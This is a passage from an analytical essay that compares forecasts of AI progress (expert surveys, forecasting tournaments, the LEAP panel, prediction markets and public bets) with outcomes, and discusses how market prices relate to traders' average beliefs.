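The answers depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions,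 so the gap doesn't show that any one respondent was inconsistent. Either date still reflects the wording of the question as well as what researchers believe.

The survey also varied how it asked for forecasts. Some people named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and others gave the chance within fixed numbers of years. The second group predicted later dates. A reanalysis that pooled all these versions put the median researcher's chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of researchers were below 1% and a quarter above 60%. Nobody had answered about those exact years, so the figures come from curves fitted to each person's three answers.

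The main forecasts are not due for decades, but the 2016 survey included narrower milestones, some of which can already be judged. The median forecast for AI writing a good high-school essay was about 2026, and GPT-4 could do that in 2023. The median for a robot folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant was about 2022, which was too early. Researchers expected AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in about 2059. The AI would also have to choose the theorems itself and prove them routinely, so the results of 2026 do not fully meet that milestone, but 2059 now looks very late.

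Researchers have also changed their forecasts quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. A single revision like that is compatible with good forecasting, because ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and gave researchers new information.

### Tournaments and panels

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and many nearer events. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four of these were about AI performance on tests, including the MATH and MMLU benchmarks from Barnett and Besiroglu's list and QuALITY, a test of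 reading long texts. The table, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had given to the actual result.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate on every question. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. That overstates the evidence, because the four results rose together, but the superforecasters still did poorly for people chosen for their forecasting records.

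The superforecasters did not do worse overall, since the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations across all 38 questions, which was not statistically significant. The forecasters also did not underestimate technology in general, and they expected far more progress on clean energy than there was. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

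Individual forecasters, whether superforecasters or experts, failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend. This suggests that an AI researcher's probability should at least be compared with a plain extrapolation. Barnett came to the same conclusion about the milestones he had bet on.

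Accuracy on the short-term questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk, so giving more weight to the 2100 forecasts of people who had done well by 2025 would make little difference.

Forecasts for the end of 2025, collected in a survey, were more accurate. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, and ranked them by accuracy. About three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

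| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
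| Americans who name technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters' predictions were close to the actual results on two of the five benchmarks and too low on two others. They also underestimated revenue by almost a factor of two, even though they were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone. The $4.7 billion starting figure was months out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, and many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

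The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings. If the probabilities were right and the events independent, all three increases would happen 12% of the time, so these three outcomes are not enough to show that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

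People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted AI milestones about as accurately as those who expected them later. They probably disagreed about what benchmark scores mean, which the benchmarks cannot settle.

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Its writers later found, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), that measurable progress in the first year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly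 been too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public monthly to track their beliefs over time. For *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered between mid-August and mid-September 2025. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and the proof came fourteen months after the survey closed.

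In June 2026 the panel revisited a question from its first wave for the first time, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Repeating questions shows how fast people revise their views, but those views can't be scored until the outcomes are known. The panel's nearer-term questions, such as those on company valuations and hiring in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, should provide some outcomes sooner.

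### What a market price says about average belief

Prediction markets combine many people's beliefs into one price, and economists disagree about how to read it, a dispute Maresca outlines. Charles Manski argued in 2006 that when risk-neutral traders disagree, the price only puts limits on their average belief. For example, suppose all the traders have the same budget and each stakes all of it, as a risk-neutral person would.

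1. A trader whose credence is above the price q buys 1/q contracts for each dollar in her budget. One whose credence is below q sells 1/(1 − q) contracts per dollar.
2. Every contract needs a buyer and a seller, so the market balances when (share of traders above q) / q = (share below q) / (1 − q).
3. The two shares add up to 1, so the share of traders with credences above the price must equal the price itself.

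At a price of 0.30, 30% of the traders think the milestone is more than 30% likely, but we can't tell from the price how much more. The average credence of all the traders could be anywhere from 0.09, if the buyers are barely above 0.30 and everyone else is at zero, to 0.51, if the buyers are certain and everyone else is just below 0.30. In general, at a price of q, the average lies between q² and 2q − q².

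Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that prices are much more informative if traders have ordinary risk aversion. If traders have logarithmic utility, the price equals the wealth-weighted average of their credences, because each trader follows the Kelly rule and buys or sells in proportion to her wealth and to the gap between her credence and the price.

The two theories can give very different prices for the same traders. If seven of ten equally rich traders give a milestone a 5% chance and the other three give it 40%, their average credence is 15.5%. The price is also 15.5% if the traders have logarithmic utility, but it is 30% if they are risk neutral and stake everything. Real traders are probably somewhere in between. Many set aside a sum they can afford to lose and may be willing to stake all of it, as Manski assumes, but Holt and Laury found that people are cautious even with a few dollars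 at stake.

Market prices have a good record in fields with many outcomes. In five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time, and their average election-eve error was 1.33 points. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* covers an October 2026 paper on about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Prices on distant events, which include many AI milestones, have also tended to be too close to 50%.

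Markets on AI milestones have been both too optimistic and too cautious. Forecasters were too optimistic that a model would pass Alexander's image bet during 2023. Prediction market users gave that a 62% chance, and Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), where 85 people forecast without staking money, shows 90%. The market on Litt's bet was too cautious. It stood at 63% in April 2026, when Litt himself already expected to lose, and he conceded four months later.

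### Has money made AI forecasts more accurate?

The IMO question gives the nearest thing to a direct comparison, because several groups forecast almost the same event in 2022.

| Forecaster | At stake | Chance of an AI gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | rewards for accuracy and persuasion | 2.3% |
| Christiano | credit with readers | 8% |
| Domain experts in the tournament | rewards for accuracy and persuasion | 8.6% |
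| Yudkowsky | credit with readers | 16% |
| Manifold traders | play money | 40% |

The people rewarded for accuracy were among the furthest from the outcome, and the play-money market was the closest. The market had been at 58% until one user sold it down to 40%, remarking that the long wait would lock up the funds. But this is only one event, the market had few traders and behaved oddly in its early days, and the groups differed in much more than what they had at stake. Within the tournament, where everyone had the same rewards, the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so knowing the subject seems to have mattered more than the incentive.

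Real-money and play-money prices are hard to compare when the questions are worded differently. In 2025, before the contest, a commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* pointed out that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another replied that the real-money question was probably about an open-source AI, which is a harder target. If so, both prices could have been reasonable.

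So far there is no good evidence that betting money has made forecasts of AI milestones more accurate. The bets clearly made people write down terms that a judge could apply, and this made Alexander and Vitor's bet much better. Without the five prompts and the judge, Alexander's claim of victory in September 2022 might have stood.

Paying for accuracy can improve forecasts in other settings. In a 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, people paid for accuracy forecast the following weeks better than people whose prizes were awarded at random. A similar design would work for AI if the questions were about next month's benchmark scores or company revenue, and half of the researchers were paid for accuracy and the other half a flat fee. A hundred questions would not be enough unless they covered quite different kinds of progress.
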